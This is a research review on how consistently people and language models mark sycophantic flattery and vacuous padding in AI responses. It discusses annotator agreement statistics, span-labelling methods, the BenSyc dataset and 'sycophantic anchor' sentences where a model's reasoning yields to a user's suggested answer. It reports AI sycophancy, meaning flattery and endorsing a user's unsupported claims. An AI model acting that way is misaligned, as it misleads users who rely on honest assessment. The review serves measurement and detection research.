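The evidence that agreement on sycophancy depends on having a reference answer is weaker than it looks, because it rests mainly on comparing one study with others that used different texts, annotators and coefficients. Two authors reached 0.74 on excessive praise without a reference answer. The finding that people agree less on finer distinctions than on a general verdict is better supported, because it comes from studies in which the same people labelled the same material. However, annotators in the three-condition pilot agreed slightly better on degradation than on the final label.

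Asking annotators to mark spans rather than judge whole responses may not by itself reduce agreement by much. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a study of toxic language, annotators reached an alpha of 0.56 on whether a text was toxic and 0.55 on which words made it toxic. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the alpha for spans gave partial credit for overlap and only three of the original six annotators marked spans. They had also been through three rounds of training.

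Toxicity often lies in particular words, though, and praise is the only part of sycophancy that is much like that. A reasonable guess is that trained annotators would find the same compliments about as often as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, but would agree less on whether each was excessive if they had not developed a standard together. Agreement on endorsement would depend largely on whether someone had checked the user's claim beforehand. Agreement on accepted premises could be as low as it was on the stage at which reasoning drifts, because both require the annotator to choose a starting point for something that may develop over several sentences.

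Li and colleagues told their annotators to identify the user's cue and the evidence for a shift in each exchange, but they report agreement only on the verdicts. If the annotators copied out those passages, anyone with the records could calculate an overlap F1. With only 48 invented exchanges, the figure would be rough, but it would directly measure whether people who agree that a reply is sycophantic point to the same words.

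## How far people agree on vacuous text

Several studies have asked people to mark any empty or padded passages they found, though nobody seems to have done the same for sycophancy. In the most thorough, a study of slop by Shaib and colleagues, annotators appeared to agree fairly well on which passages were at fault but hardly at all on which texts were slop.

### What the copy-editors marked

The labels grew out of the survey of 19 experts. Nine of their definitions of slop mentioned relevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five density. Shaib and colleagues then hired five professional copy-editors for a pilot, in which each marked the same ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. The editors disagreed mostly about terminology and strategy, such as whether to label every fault or only the worst ones. After discussion, seven labels remained: density, relevance,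 factuality, bias, coherence, structure (repetition and formulaic patterns) and tone.

Three of the editors continued to the main study and calibrated their labels in three rounds of guided discussion. All three marked the same 45 news articles, some written by people and some by models, and the same 10 answers. They first decided whether a text was slop, then highlighted passages and assigned one or more codes to each.

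The researchers compared the highlights using span precision, the share of one editor's highlighted text that another editor also highlighted, regardless of which code either editor gave it. Span precision was 0.80, 0.67 and 0.64 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa for the verdict on the whole text was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

Agreement between the editors was low on AC1, at 0.07 to 0.21, as well as on kappa. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks poor here because slop was uncommon, but the editors called 36 per cent of the texts slop on average, which is not very rare. If that rate held for every pair, the AC1 values imply that two editors gave the same verdict on 50 to 57 per cent of the texts. Two editors who labelled texts at random at that rate would agree on 54 per cent.

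### Why the overlap looks high

Span precision, like F1, is not corrected for chance, so it rises as people mark more text. The most active editor highlighted about 13 passages per news article, covering roughly a quarter of its length. The other two editors' highlights covered about 14 and 6 per cent. Marks placed at random would overlap with the most active editor's about a quarter of the time, which is too little to explain precision of 0.64 or more.

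The way the formula scores unmarked paragraphs may explain more. It gives a score of 1 when neither editor has marked anything, and the researchers report precision for articles at the paragraph level. Suppose two editors both leave 14 of an article's 20 paragraphs unmarked, and in each of the other six, a third of one editor's highlighted text matches the other's. The average precision is (14 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 20 = 0.80, even though most of the highlighted text does not match.

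The 0.80 figure is for the two editors who marked least. One of them highlighted more than twice as much text per article as the other, so much of the first editor's highlighting cannot have matched the second's. The editors probably agreed to some extent on where the faults were, but these figures don't show that four-fifths of their marks coincided.

### Density under two coefficients

The researchers also calculated agreement on each code, based on whether the editors used it anywhere in a text. Two editors therefore count as agreeing on density even if they marked different paragraphs.

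| Code | Prevalence | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 49% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | 69% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Factuality | 31% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 33% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Structure | 75% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | 51% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Tone | 71% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Shaib and colleagues treat an AC1 above 0.5 as a sign of dependable annotation. Density, the code closest to vacuity, meets that standard, while relevance does not. Agreement on the two codes is equally poor when measured by kappa.

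The results for individual pairs of editors explain the difference. Two editors reached an AC1 of 0.94 on density, but a kappa of 0.37. Between them they used the density code in only four of the 55 texts. The published figures imply that one used it in two texts, the other in three, and both in one. Their AC1 is high almost entirely because neither used the code in the other 51 texts. The third editor used it in nearly half of the texts, and that editor's AC1 with the other two was 0.23 and 0.30.

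AC1 for density also falls from 0.55 to 0.45 when the ten short answers are left out, while kappa barely changes (0.17 to 0.16). An answer of 55 words has little room for padding, so the editors probably agreed easily that nothing was wrong with answers that short. Kappa is the better measure of whether these editors could find padding consistently, and its low value suggests they could not.

The same gap appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists judged whether criticisms of published papers were correct. On criticisms by human reviewers, pairs of scientists agreed 84.7 per cent of the time, with an AC1 of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.12. The scientists agreed least on whether a correct criticism was significant. That is a little like judging vacuity, since a vacuous sentence may be true and still not worth reading.

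Some of the disagreement between the copy-editors may come from an overlap between two codes. The guide describes low density as text that is "verbose but conveys little actual information", and verbosity, which the final scheme places under tone, as "excessive wordiness relative to the information conveyed". An editor could reasonably put the same padded sentence under either code. Merging the two would remove that choice, but it would not resolve disagreements over texts in which only one editor saw any padding.

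### What the marks say about the verdict

Editors more often judged a text to be slop when it had more marked spans. The correlation was 0.63 overall, 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers. All seven codes predicted whether editors judged a text to be slop, which Shaib and colleagues take as validation of their taxonomy.

This correlation is some evidence that the marks capture things that bother readers. But the same editor gave both the verdict and the marks, and the instructions told editors to highlight passages if their verdict was yes, so some of the correlation could come from editors justifying a decision they had already made. A stronger test would use one editor's marks to predict another's verdict.

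The editors also differed in which codes predicted their verdict that a text was slop. For one editor, density, relevance, factuality and bias were all strongly associated with that verdict. For another, density was the only significant predictor. No code was a significant predictor for the editor who marked the most, even though that editor found low density in nearly half of the texts. So even a perfect count of vacuous passages might not predict whether a given reader would dislike the text.

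### What professional writers cut

Edits can also serve as marks, since they show which phrases a writer chose to delete or rewrite. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had 18 writers with creative-writing training improve 1,057 paragraphs of model-written fiction and non-fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits and assigned each to one of seven categories. Needless or redundant exposition accounted for 18 per cent of the edits and clichés for 17 per cent.

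The categories came from an earlier round in which eight writers described problems in their own words and produced about 50 labels. One writer's "Show don't tell" corresponded to another's "Unnecessary because implied", so some of the apparent disagreement was only a difference in wording.

Fixed categories did not remove the remaining disagreement. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. Their average span precision was 0.57, but only 0.23 when the category also had to match. So when two writers chose the same text, they gave it the same category about 40 per cent of the time. Given how often the writers used each category overall, random labels would match about 19 per cent of the time.

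In one paragraph, two writers selected the same words, "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called the phrase a cliché and replaced it with a plain statement that the numbers stared back, while the other called it needless exposition and deleted it. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider both labels correct, since an overused phrase often tells readers something they could have inferred. A scheme that allows only one label per span would count this as a disagreement.

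The writers also differed in how much they changed, with one of the three making 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. As with the highlights that CH-Wang and colleagues collected, an untouched phrase was not necessarily a good one. Instructions can also affect how much editors change. The guidelines for *Beemo* (2024), another collection of model responses edited by experts, recommended changing between 20 and 40 per cent of each response. Editors working to such a target may alter acceptable sentences to meet it, or leave bad ones unchanged once they have met it.

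In the creative-writing data, needless exposition was a poor guide to overall quality. Writers made fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording in paragraphs they had rated highly, but about as many for needless exposition as in other paragraphs. In the slop study, however, low density went with a worse verdict. The results may differ because the types of writing differ, or because editors trim sentences out of habit even in paragraphs they like.

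The edits were useful despite the low agreement. Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each paragraph, with 1 as the best, and the version edited by a writer had an average rank of about 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the unedited text. Different cuts can improve the same paragraph, so two editors may mark different words and both improve it.

### Repeated, irrelevant or already known

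A sentence may add nothing because it repeats earlier text, does not help answer the question, or tells the reader something they already know. Annotators need different information to judge each kind of vacuity, which seems to affect how well they agree.

Repetition should be the easiest kind of vacuous text to mark, because the earlier mention is there in the text. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained crowd workers to mark ten kinds of problem in news-style paragraphs, most of them machine-written. Their "redundant" label covers only repetition, and workers had to mark the earlier mention as well as the repeated one. Ten workers read each paragraph. When the researchers compared one worker with the other nine combined, F1 for redundancy was 0.50, the highest of the ten kinds.

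Nearly everything one worker marked as redundant had a match among the other nine workers' marks (precision 0.88), but a single worker found only about a third of what the nine found together (recall 0.35). Pooling nine people's marks makes a match easier to get and full coverage harder, so comparing two individual workers might not show the same pattern. The paragraphs came from GPT-2, GPT-3 and similar models, whose repetition was often obvious. Current models are more likely to repeat a point in new words, which is probably harder to spot.

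Even when annotators notice a repetition, they may disagree about which part to mark. Kashefi, Lucas and Hwa (2018), in *Semantic Pleonasm Detection*, highlighted two neighbouring words of similar meaning in each of 3,019 sentences from restaurant reviews. Crowd workers decided whether to delete the first word, the second, both or neither. Fleiss' kappa was 0.482 for whether the sentence contained a redundant word and 0.384 for which word it was. In "plain pure fruit pulp", either adjective could go, because each is redundant only alongside the other. A rule such as "mark the later mention" would settle the choice.

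The slop study does not support putting repetition first, since kappa for structure was only 0.13. But this is weak evidence about repetition alone, because the structure code combined repetition with formulaic writing and the comparison covered whole articles.

Relevance depends on the question, which annotators can usually see. The guide for the slop study gives an example of irrelevance in which a user asks how to improve their marathon time and is told that running is excellent exercise with many health benefits. In the study by Dou and colleagues, text that was unrelated to the prompt or contradicted it had an F1 of 0.46, second only to redundancy.

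Less obvious cases are harder to agree on. For *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022), student annotators classified the role of each sentence in long answers and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44. They often confused sentences that answered the question with sentences that gave auxiliary information. People may agree that a sentence is on topic and still disagree about whether the answer needs it.

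Annotators may also disagree about how much surrounding text to include. NIST's *TREC 2002 Novelty Track Guidelines* (2002) report that assessors selecting relevant sentences from documents disagreed most about how many consecutive sentences to take. This was because they often added some "for context" despite instructions that discouraged it. An annotator marking irrelevant text must similarly decide whether a sentence of background is padding or helps the reader follow the next one.

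A reference answer can make the standard clearer. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared model answers about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits, with accepted human answers. It classed 65.7 per cent of the model answers as redundant, but only 4.4 per cent of the accepted ones. These labels apply to whole answers, but an accepted answer could also show annotators which sentences go beyond what the question required. The copy-editors in the slop study had no reference answers. For the 45 news articles among their 55 shared texts, they had no question either, and had to judge relevance within the article. That may be one reason their agreement on relevance was so low.

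It is hardest to judge whether the reader already knows something, because neither the text nor the question contains the answer. None of these studies described a particular reader's knowledge to annotators and asked them to mark what that reader would find uninformative. The nearest evidence is a broader judgment of emptiness in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), where participants read definitions and then labelled whole responses for "empty rhetoric". Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.18.

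Vagueness raises a similar problem, since a phrase precise enough for one purpose may be too vague for another. A customer and a lawyer, for example, might well rate the same sentence differently and both be right. Annotators for *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (2018) marked vague words and rated each sentence from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). At least three of them gave the same rating for 47.2 per cent of the sentences, and at least four did for 12.5 per cent.

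These results suggest that people can mark repetition most consistently, irrelevance slightly less consistently, and what the reader already knows least consistently. The last ranking is an inference from tasks that did not isolate the reader's knowledge.

The third sentence of the candle-shop reply, "Success depends on many factors, and planning is important", does not repeat anything earlier in the reply, so an annotator looking for repetition would not mark it. Its relevance is debatable, because it is about what makes a business succeed but does not answer the user's question of whether the plan was smart. The best reason to mark it is that the user already knows that planning matters.

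So this sentence is vacuous mainly in the way that is hardest to mark consistently, but it is an easy case. Almost any adult would already know its content, and annotators could agree on that without a description of the user. They would have more trouble if the sentence had instead been advice to include rent in the forecast, because they can't tell from the user's message how much the user knows about running a shop.

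## How well models mark spans

A language model can mark far more text than people can, for much less money. In one task Kasner and colleagues set, marking 1,000 short texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. But a chatbot-style model can't mark words directly. It can only write text, and a program then has to work out from that text where the spans are.

### Tags, positions and quotations

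*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three families. In tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts markers around each span. In indexing, it gives the positions where each span starts and ends. In matching, it quotes the words of the span, and a program searches the text for them. To mark "brilliant and brave" in the candle-shop reply, the model would copy the entire reply with tags around those three words, give the character positions 8 and 26, or quote just the three words.

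Tagging goes wrong when the model doesn't copy the text exactly. Models tend to correct typos, capitalization and even factual mistakes as they copy, and the program then can't match the copy to the original. Tagging also makes the output at least as long as the text, however few spans there are.

Models get character positions wrong because they process tokens and learn only indirectly how many characters each one contains. A model that answered 11 and 29 instead of 8 and 26 would mark "lliant and brave id". Almaghout and colleagues asked four models to give the position and wording of each translation error, and for every model, at least 80 per cent of the positions did not match the quoted words. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers ignored the positions and located the errors by searching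 for the quoted words.

Matching a model's quote to the text fails if the model misquotes. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 wrote "Saint-Gaudens" where the text had spaces around the hyphen, so the search found nothing. Matching can also mark the wrong span if the quoted words occur more than once. Almaghout and colleagues took the first occurrence, which is reasonable for translation errors but would be a bad rule for vacuity, because when a response repeats a sentence word for word, the redundant copy is normally the later one.

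Semin and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, using open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Three tasks were finding names, grammatical errors and translation errors. The fourth was an artificial task designed to make repetition a problem. For example, a model might have to find every word followed by "dry" in a random sequence, except where "house" came just before. The table gives overlap F1, out of 100, for Llama 3.3, a model from 2024.

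| How the model returned spans | Names | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in a copy of the text | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Character positions | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Character positions, with position numbers inserted in the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Quotations | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Quotations, with the number of the occurrence | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Quoting worked as well as tagging for names, which seldom repeat. It did much worse on the repeated patterns until the model also had to state which occurrence it was quoting. Tagging gave the most consistent results across all four tasks and was the best method for grammatical errors.

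The researchers also devised LogitMatch, a method that prevents misquotation by restricting which tokens the model can generate inside a quotation. The first token must come from the text, and after that the model can only continue the passage or close the quotation. LogitMatch raised the score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on grammatical errors from 15.5 to 23.0, but the same model scored 31.3 with tags. The method requires control over how the model generates each token, so it suits models that researchers run themselves.

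A developer can therefore largely solve the problem of output format, but the marks can still be poor. Using tags, Gemma 4, the strongest model in the comparison on most tasks, scored 88.9 on names and only 14.2 on translation errors. It could evidently return spans in the required form, but it often didn't mark the same errors as the human annotators.

Even when the task is marking names, a model's good score in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), a newer version of the benchmark that Semin and colleagues used for names, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average F1 of 0.497, compared with 0.741 between people. It did better than two small models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All three models date from 2025, and the texts differ from those in the earlier comparison. But marking names is one of the best-defined kinds of span annotation, so the result is a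 reason not to assume that a capable model will follow any given project's conventions.

### Matching crowdworkers but not experts

Kasner and colleagues gave six models the same guidelines that human annotators had and asked them to quote each span, label it and give a reason. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They marked errors in translations and in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. They also marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles.

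On the texts generated from data, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test at least as well as two of those crowdworkers agreed with each other. On propaganda, Claude agreed with the expert annotators better than the other models did, with a gamma of 0.16. The experts had reached 0.31 with each other before they settled their differences.

Matching the crowdworkers was a modest achievement, because the researchers judged fewer than half of the crowdworkers' marks correct. They reviewed 216 of the models' marks without seeing which model had made each one, and judged 49.5 per cent correct. They reviewed 108 of the crowdworkers' marks in the same way and judged 45.3 per cent correct. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the models' marks came from both the data texts and the propaganda articles, while the crowdworkers' came only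 from the data texts. Only one reviewer judged each mark. The sample also contained equal numbers of each model's marks from every category in a task, so rare categories counted for more than they would in ordinary use.

The review also showed that agreement scores penalise models for marking real faults that people had missed, labelled differently or marked with different boundaries. The model marks that reviewers judged correct shared only 24 per cent of their characters with human marks of the same category, and 51 per cent with human marks of any category. Even a perfect annotator would score badly against these human marks. However, the review covered only the marks that models made, so it doesn't measure the faults they missed.

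Some of the models' mistakes would probably recur when marking sycophancy and vacuity. The models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. They also marked text too readily, for example calling a rounded number misleading or a subjective phrase such as "long-lasting usage" a factual error. A model told to look for flattery could similarly mark every "thank you". GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage was accurate.

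Asking a model to reason before answering did not reliably help. Llama 3.3 marked 0.8 spans per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.09, because its reasoning excused real errors. The three models trained to reason did better. Reviewers judged 56.4 per cent of their marks correct, which implies about 43 per cent for the other three. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the higher figure is the better guide to current models, though all six models tested are well out of date.

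### Errors of meaning and errors of taste

The translation study by Almaghout and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how much agreement depends on the kind of fault. The table gives F1 on texts from a 2023 translation competition, counting any overlap between spans as a match. In every row except the first, the two annotators also had to give the error the same category.

| Type of error | Between people | Between models and people |
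|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Register (too formal or informal) | 0.00 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The four models came close to people on mistranslation, the most common error, which an annotator can check against the original. Awkward wording and register are more like padding and flattery, because the annotator has to judge whether the wording suits the reader. People agreed with each other at only 0.19 on awkward wording and not at all on register. Scores for rare categories are unstable, and some annotators may have marked the same words under another label. Still, comparing a model with people on register isn't useful if people don't agree with each other on it.

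People agreed on omissions about as well as on mistranslations, although an omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark. Annotators in this kind of project can also mark the original text, where the missing content appears. This lends some support to recording a sycophantic omission by marking the claim in the user's message that needed an answer. But unlike an original text, which shows exactly what its translation should contain, a user's message about a candle shop doesn't show which warnings the reply should include.

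The gap between models and people was wider on texts from a 2025 competition, with models at 0.30 to 0.31 and people at 0.45. This may be because the models had seen the 2023 annotations during training, while the 2025 ones were probably too recent. But the 2025 annotators also used a simpler scheme and covered more languages, so the comparison can't establish that prior exposure explains the wider gap.

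About 60 per cent of the translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions required a score of zero for such translations. People followed them, but the models gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. The fault was in the text as a whole, so no single sentence would have looked wrong to someone who had forgotten the instruction. Similarly, a model could check each sentence of the candle-shop reply, find nothing false, and miss that the reply never mentions the risk.

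More recent models seem to do better, although the evidence is limited. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2's error spans matched those of professional annotators with an average F1 of 0.55, higher than the scores for Mistral-Large, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4. The models and the professionals often marked different boundaries and sometimes differed on what counted as an error. The 0.55 can't be compared directly with the 0.51 that Almaghout and colleagues found between people, because the two studies used different texts and a different rule for matching spans.

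*AlphaDiana* (2026) tested the still newer GPT-5.6-sol, but on whole records of how AI agents tried to solve reasoning problems. The model and two people decided which of 17 kinds of error each record contained. Kappa averaged 0.54 between the model and the people and was 0.47 between the two people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A recent model can thus agree with people about as well as they agree with each other on which errors a record contains, but this result doesn't show whether it would mark the same steps.

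### GPT-5 and the copy-editors' marks

Shaib and colleagues directly tested how well a model marks vacuity. They gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, the guide their copy-editors had used and asked it to extract the passages that made a text slop. They then calculated its character-level precision and recall against the editors' marks.

The paper gives two sets of results for the same experiment. According to the main text, GPT-5 had a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.12 without examples, and 0.13 and 0.19 with five examples. The table gives 0.14 and 0.11 without examples, and 0.13 and 0.10 with five. The researchers take recall being higher than precision as a sign that the model can find some of the relevant passages, but in the table recall is lower than precision. In both versions, more than four-fifths of the text GPT-5 marked was text the editors had left alone, and it missed more than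 four-fifths of what they had marked.

These scores may be no better than chance. Marks placed at random would have a precision equal to the share of the text that the editors marked. In the news articles, that share ranged from about 6 to 25 per cent, depending on the editor. GPT-5's precision falls within this range.

Shaib and colleagues then ran GPT-5 on the news articles once for each of the seven codes. It marked at least one passage in 80 per cent of the articles, and the editors did so in 82 per cent. The model's precision for whole articles was 0.81, but choosing articles at random would have given 0.82, because the editors had marked passages in that share of them. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model largely agrees with people about which articles contain such passages.

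On the exact passages, average precision was 0.16 and recall 0.03. This recall is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. GPT-5 made 374 marks averaging 81 characters, about 30,000 characters in all, and the editors made 135 marks averaging 163 characters, about 22,000. Recall should therefore be higher than precision, because both scores count the same overlapping text and recall divides it by the editors' smaller total. Averaging over articles or codes could explain part of the discrepancy, but recall was only about one-fifth of precision, which suggests that the scores and the counts come from different data.

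Of the codes, GPT-5 located low density best, with a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.08, and irrelevance worst, at 0.05 and 0.02. This fits the earlier suggestion that the editors had trouble with relevance because the news articles came without a question. GPT-5 had no question either.

A much smaller model, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5 after fine-tuning on the editors' marks, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. So the marks follow some pattern that a model can learn, even though GPT-5 did not learn it from the guide and a handful of examples. The pattern may be what makes writing vacuous, or just the habits of these three editors. Testing the trained model against a fourth editor's marks would help show which.

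Models did no better at judging whole texts. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called between 3 and 8 per cent of the texts slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and each model's agreement with the editors was close to zero (measured by kappa). But the editors hardly agreed with each other either, so this experiment can't show that the models were worse judges of slop.

### Evidence for sycophancy in BenSyc

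*BenSyc* comes close to asking models to mark sycophantic spans. It contains 1,078 Reddit posts from Bengali-speaking communities, each paired with another user's reply. The researchers asked more than 15 models to decide whether the reply was sycophantic towards the poster and to copy the exact phrase that supported the decision.

Llama 3.3 scored highest, with a macro-F1 of 61.8. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and random guessing would score about 50 on this data. The score measures only whether the model labeled the whole comment correctly, not whether it picked the right phrase.

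BenSyc's evidence phrases would be a poor answer key as they stand. Its *Label and Count Policy* states that they are not always exact quotations from the comment. The dataset records which phrases are exact, and the policy advises treating the rest as explanatory notes until someone corrects them. Matching has the same weakness. An annotator or model that writes "says the plan is realistic" has explained the verdict on the candle-shop reply without marking any words in it.

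A more serious problem is that the labels conflict with the models' instructions. The researchers labelled a comment sycophantic if it supported the poster in any way, including with reassurance or supportive advice, but the models were told that emotional support alone is not sycophancy. Suppose someone writes that they can't get over a breakup, and a commenter replies, "That sounds painful. It will get easier." The dataset's rule makes this reply sycophantic, so a model that followed its instructions and judged it not sycophantic would lose points.

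The results suggest that this happened often. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 80.3 per cent and a recall of 31.9 per cent, so it was usually right when it called a comment sycophantic but missed about two-thirds of the comments labelled sycophantic. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to recognise subtle validation. But the conflicting definitions seem a better explanation, because GPT-5.5 had also proposed the first version of the labels, which people then corrected.

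Results on the five-way version of the task support the same conclusion. Models had to distinguish invalidation, neutral comments, support, validation and escalation, so they could recognise support without having to call it sycophantic. Gemma 4 scored 61.7 on this task, where guessing would give about 20 at most, but only 51.2 on the yes-or-no task, barely better than chance. Since it could sort comments into five groups, its low yes-or-no score probably means it was given a different definition from the one used for the labels.

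Counting support as sycophancy is also hard to defend. Comforting someone implies no view about whether they are right, so it is not agreement beyond what the facts support. *BenSyc* says that not all emotional support is harmful, and treats it as a mild form of siding with the poster. The later label policy says that support is not defined as sycophantic at all, because the two sets of labels were separate tasks. A project that used the yes-or-no labels to choose training spans would teach its model to treat emotional support as a fault.

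Detectors trained for one narrow kind of sycophancy may avoid this confusion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, found that a detector can tell from a single response whether a model has reversed its position to suit the user, though less reliably for models whose responses were not in its training data. Such a detector labels the whole response and does not identify the words responsible.

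### Sentences that change the answer

Duszenko's method for finding sycophantic anchors picks out particular sentences without relying on anyone's reading of them. A sentence counts as an anchor if it lowers the model's share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. For example, if the model answers correctly in 16 of 20 continuations that start just before a sentence, but in only 4 of 20 that start just after it, the share falls by 60 points and the sentence is an anchor.

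The experiment covered four small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for the much larger models in use in late 2026. In the largest of the four, a version of Llama, 87 per cent of the sycophantic answers had at least one strong anchor in the reasoning, usually near the beginning. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that had steered the model towards the correct answer with 74 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

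A reader may not be able to see much of this. Duszenko also trained a classifier on the words of the sentences alone, using a lower threshold for anchors. For the Llama model it reached 77 per cent, compared with 92 for the classifier that used internal activity. For one of the other models, the classifier trained on words did better. The wording therefore gives some clues, but individual anchors can look innocent. One is a sentence about how bacteria live everywhere, even in hot springs and the deep sea. No annotator looking for sycophancy would mark that sentence, and guidelines that made them do so would also make them mark many ordinary sentences about biology.

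Some of the measured changes in accuracy may also be noise. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors for the Llama model, in 509 answers with about 20 sentences of reasoning each. Most answers had no strong anchor, so those that did must have averaged ten or more. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points ten times unless it recovers almost as much in between, but only 360 sentences produced a rise of that size. Accuracy may really have swung back and forth, perhaps in unusually long stretches of reasoning. But the same small model judged whether each continuation was correct, and its mistakes could have produced part of the movement.

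An anchor also doesn't prove that the user caused the mistake. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time when nobody suggested an answer. A model that gets a question right six times out of ten without a suggestion will still sometimes get it wrong, and the sentence where it goes wrong can count as an anchor if it happens to reach the user's answer. Running the same continuations without the user's suggestion would separate the mistakes the user caused from those the model would have made anyway.

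Anchors can replace human marks for some purposes. A developer who wants to know where to interrupt a model and have it reason again needs to find the sentence that changes the outcome, whether or not anyone would find it sycophantic. A causal test is better for this than a reader's opinion. But the test takes a lot of computation, with 20 continuations for every sentence, or more than 200,000 for the 509 answers.

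Anchors, the sentences that affect what follows, can't replace human marks when the fault is in how the text treats the user. "What a brilliant and brave idea!" might not be an anchor, because it might have no effect on the advice after it, but it would still be flattery. The method would also miss most vacuous sentences, since a sentence that adds nothing is unlikely to change the answer.

Researchers could test how far the two kinds of mark coincide by giving annotators the reasoning behind Duszenko's sycophantic answers, along with the correct answers, and asking them to mark the sentence where the model gave in to the user. If their marks matched the anchors more often than chance, readers could find some causally important sentences without generating thousands of continuations. If the annotators agreed with each other but not with the anchors, they would be reliably marking something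 other than the cause.

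## How to write guidelines that annotators can follow

Written rules can greatly raise agreement, at least when people judge whole texts. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* reports a 2021 experiment on hate speech. Annotators who judged whether they personally found a post hateful reached a kappa of 0.20, while those who received detailed guidelines and judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech reached 0.78. A third group had a short prompt without the guidelines and reached only 0.15, so the gain seems to have come from the rules.

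Guidelines for spans have to settle more than a definition. Each further choice affects how well annotators agree and what their marks mean.

### What annotators see and how much they mark

Annotators of sycophancy may need to see more than the user's message. In one of the test exchanges that Li and colleagues wrote, a user calls a paragraph elegant, if a little abstract, and the model partly agrees. The intended label is "indeterminate" because the exchange leaves out the paragraph, which annotators would need to see to decide. Notes on the relevant facts can help annotators judge endorsements, but any mistake in the notes will carry over into every annotator's labels.

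Annotators can mark words, clauses or sentences. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for checking long summaries against their sources, favours smaller units such as clauses, which reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Two annotators who each reject three of thirty clauses give the summary the same score, even if they reject different clauses. This may explain part of the drop, and it means the result doesn't show that annotators agreed on which clauses to reject.

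Marking whole sentences removes most disagreement about boundaries, but a sentence can mix good and bad content. For example, marking all of "That's a brilliant plan, though rent may eat your profit for a year" would flag the warning along with the praise. Marking individual words avoids this but gives annotators many more chances to disagree.

Annotators who choose their own span boundaries need a rule for how wide a span should be. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) studied a dataset in which several people had marked the hallucinations, or unsupported statements, in the same model outputs. When each annotator was scored against the majority of the others, F1 was 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 over characters. In 22 per cent of pairs of annotations that differed, one person's marks lay inside the other's. A rule about width would help with those, but most pairs differed in other ways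 too.

One common rule is to mark as little as possible. Annotators for *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) marked the smallest spans that someone would need to change to make a response agree with its source. But according to *Enoki* (2026), people naturally tend to mark a longer phrase that includes both the fault and surrounding words that are not wrong.

Two annotators can follow a rule to mark the smallest change that would correct a sentence and still mark different words. To correct "Breaking even in a month is realistic", one might replace "realistic" with "unlikely", and the other might replace "month" with "year". Marking the whole sentence is therefore better for endorsements. Praise is usually limited to a few adjectives, so marking the smallest phrase works better for praise.

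Lenient scoring is a poor substitute for a rule about where spans begin and end. Belikova and Rykov propose a score that counts a mark as correct if it lies entirely inside the reference span. In their test, single-character marks inside the reference spans scored a perfect 1, though they covered about 3 per cent of the reference text.

### Labels, overlaps and omissions

Annotators generally agree more when there are fewer labels. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a way of evaluating translations in which annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type. They agreed more than under the older scheme with detailed types, and worked 32 per cent faster. Agreement is especially low on rare types. In the translation data that Almaghout and colleagues examined, F1 between people was 0.07 for wording inappropriate to its context and 0.02 for "other".

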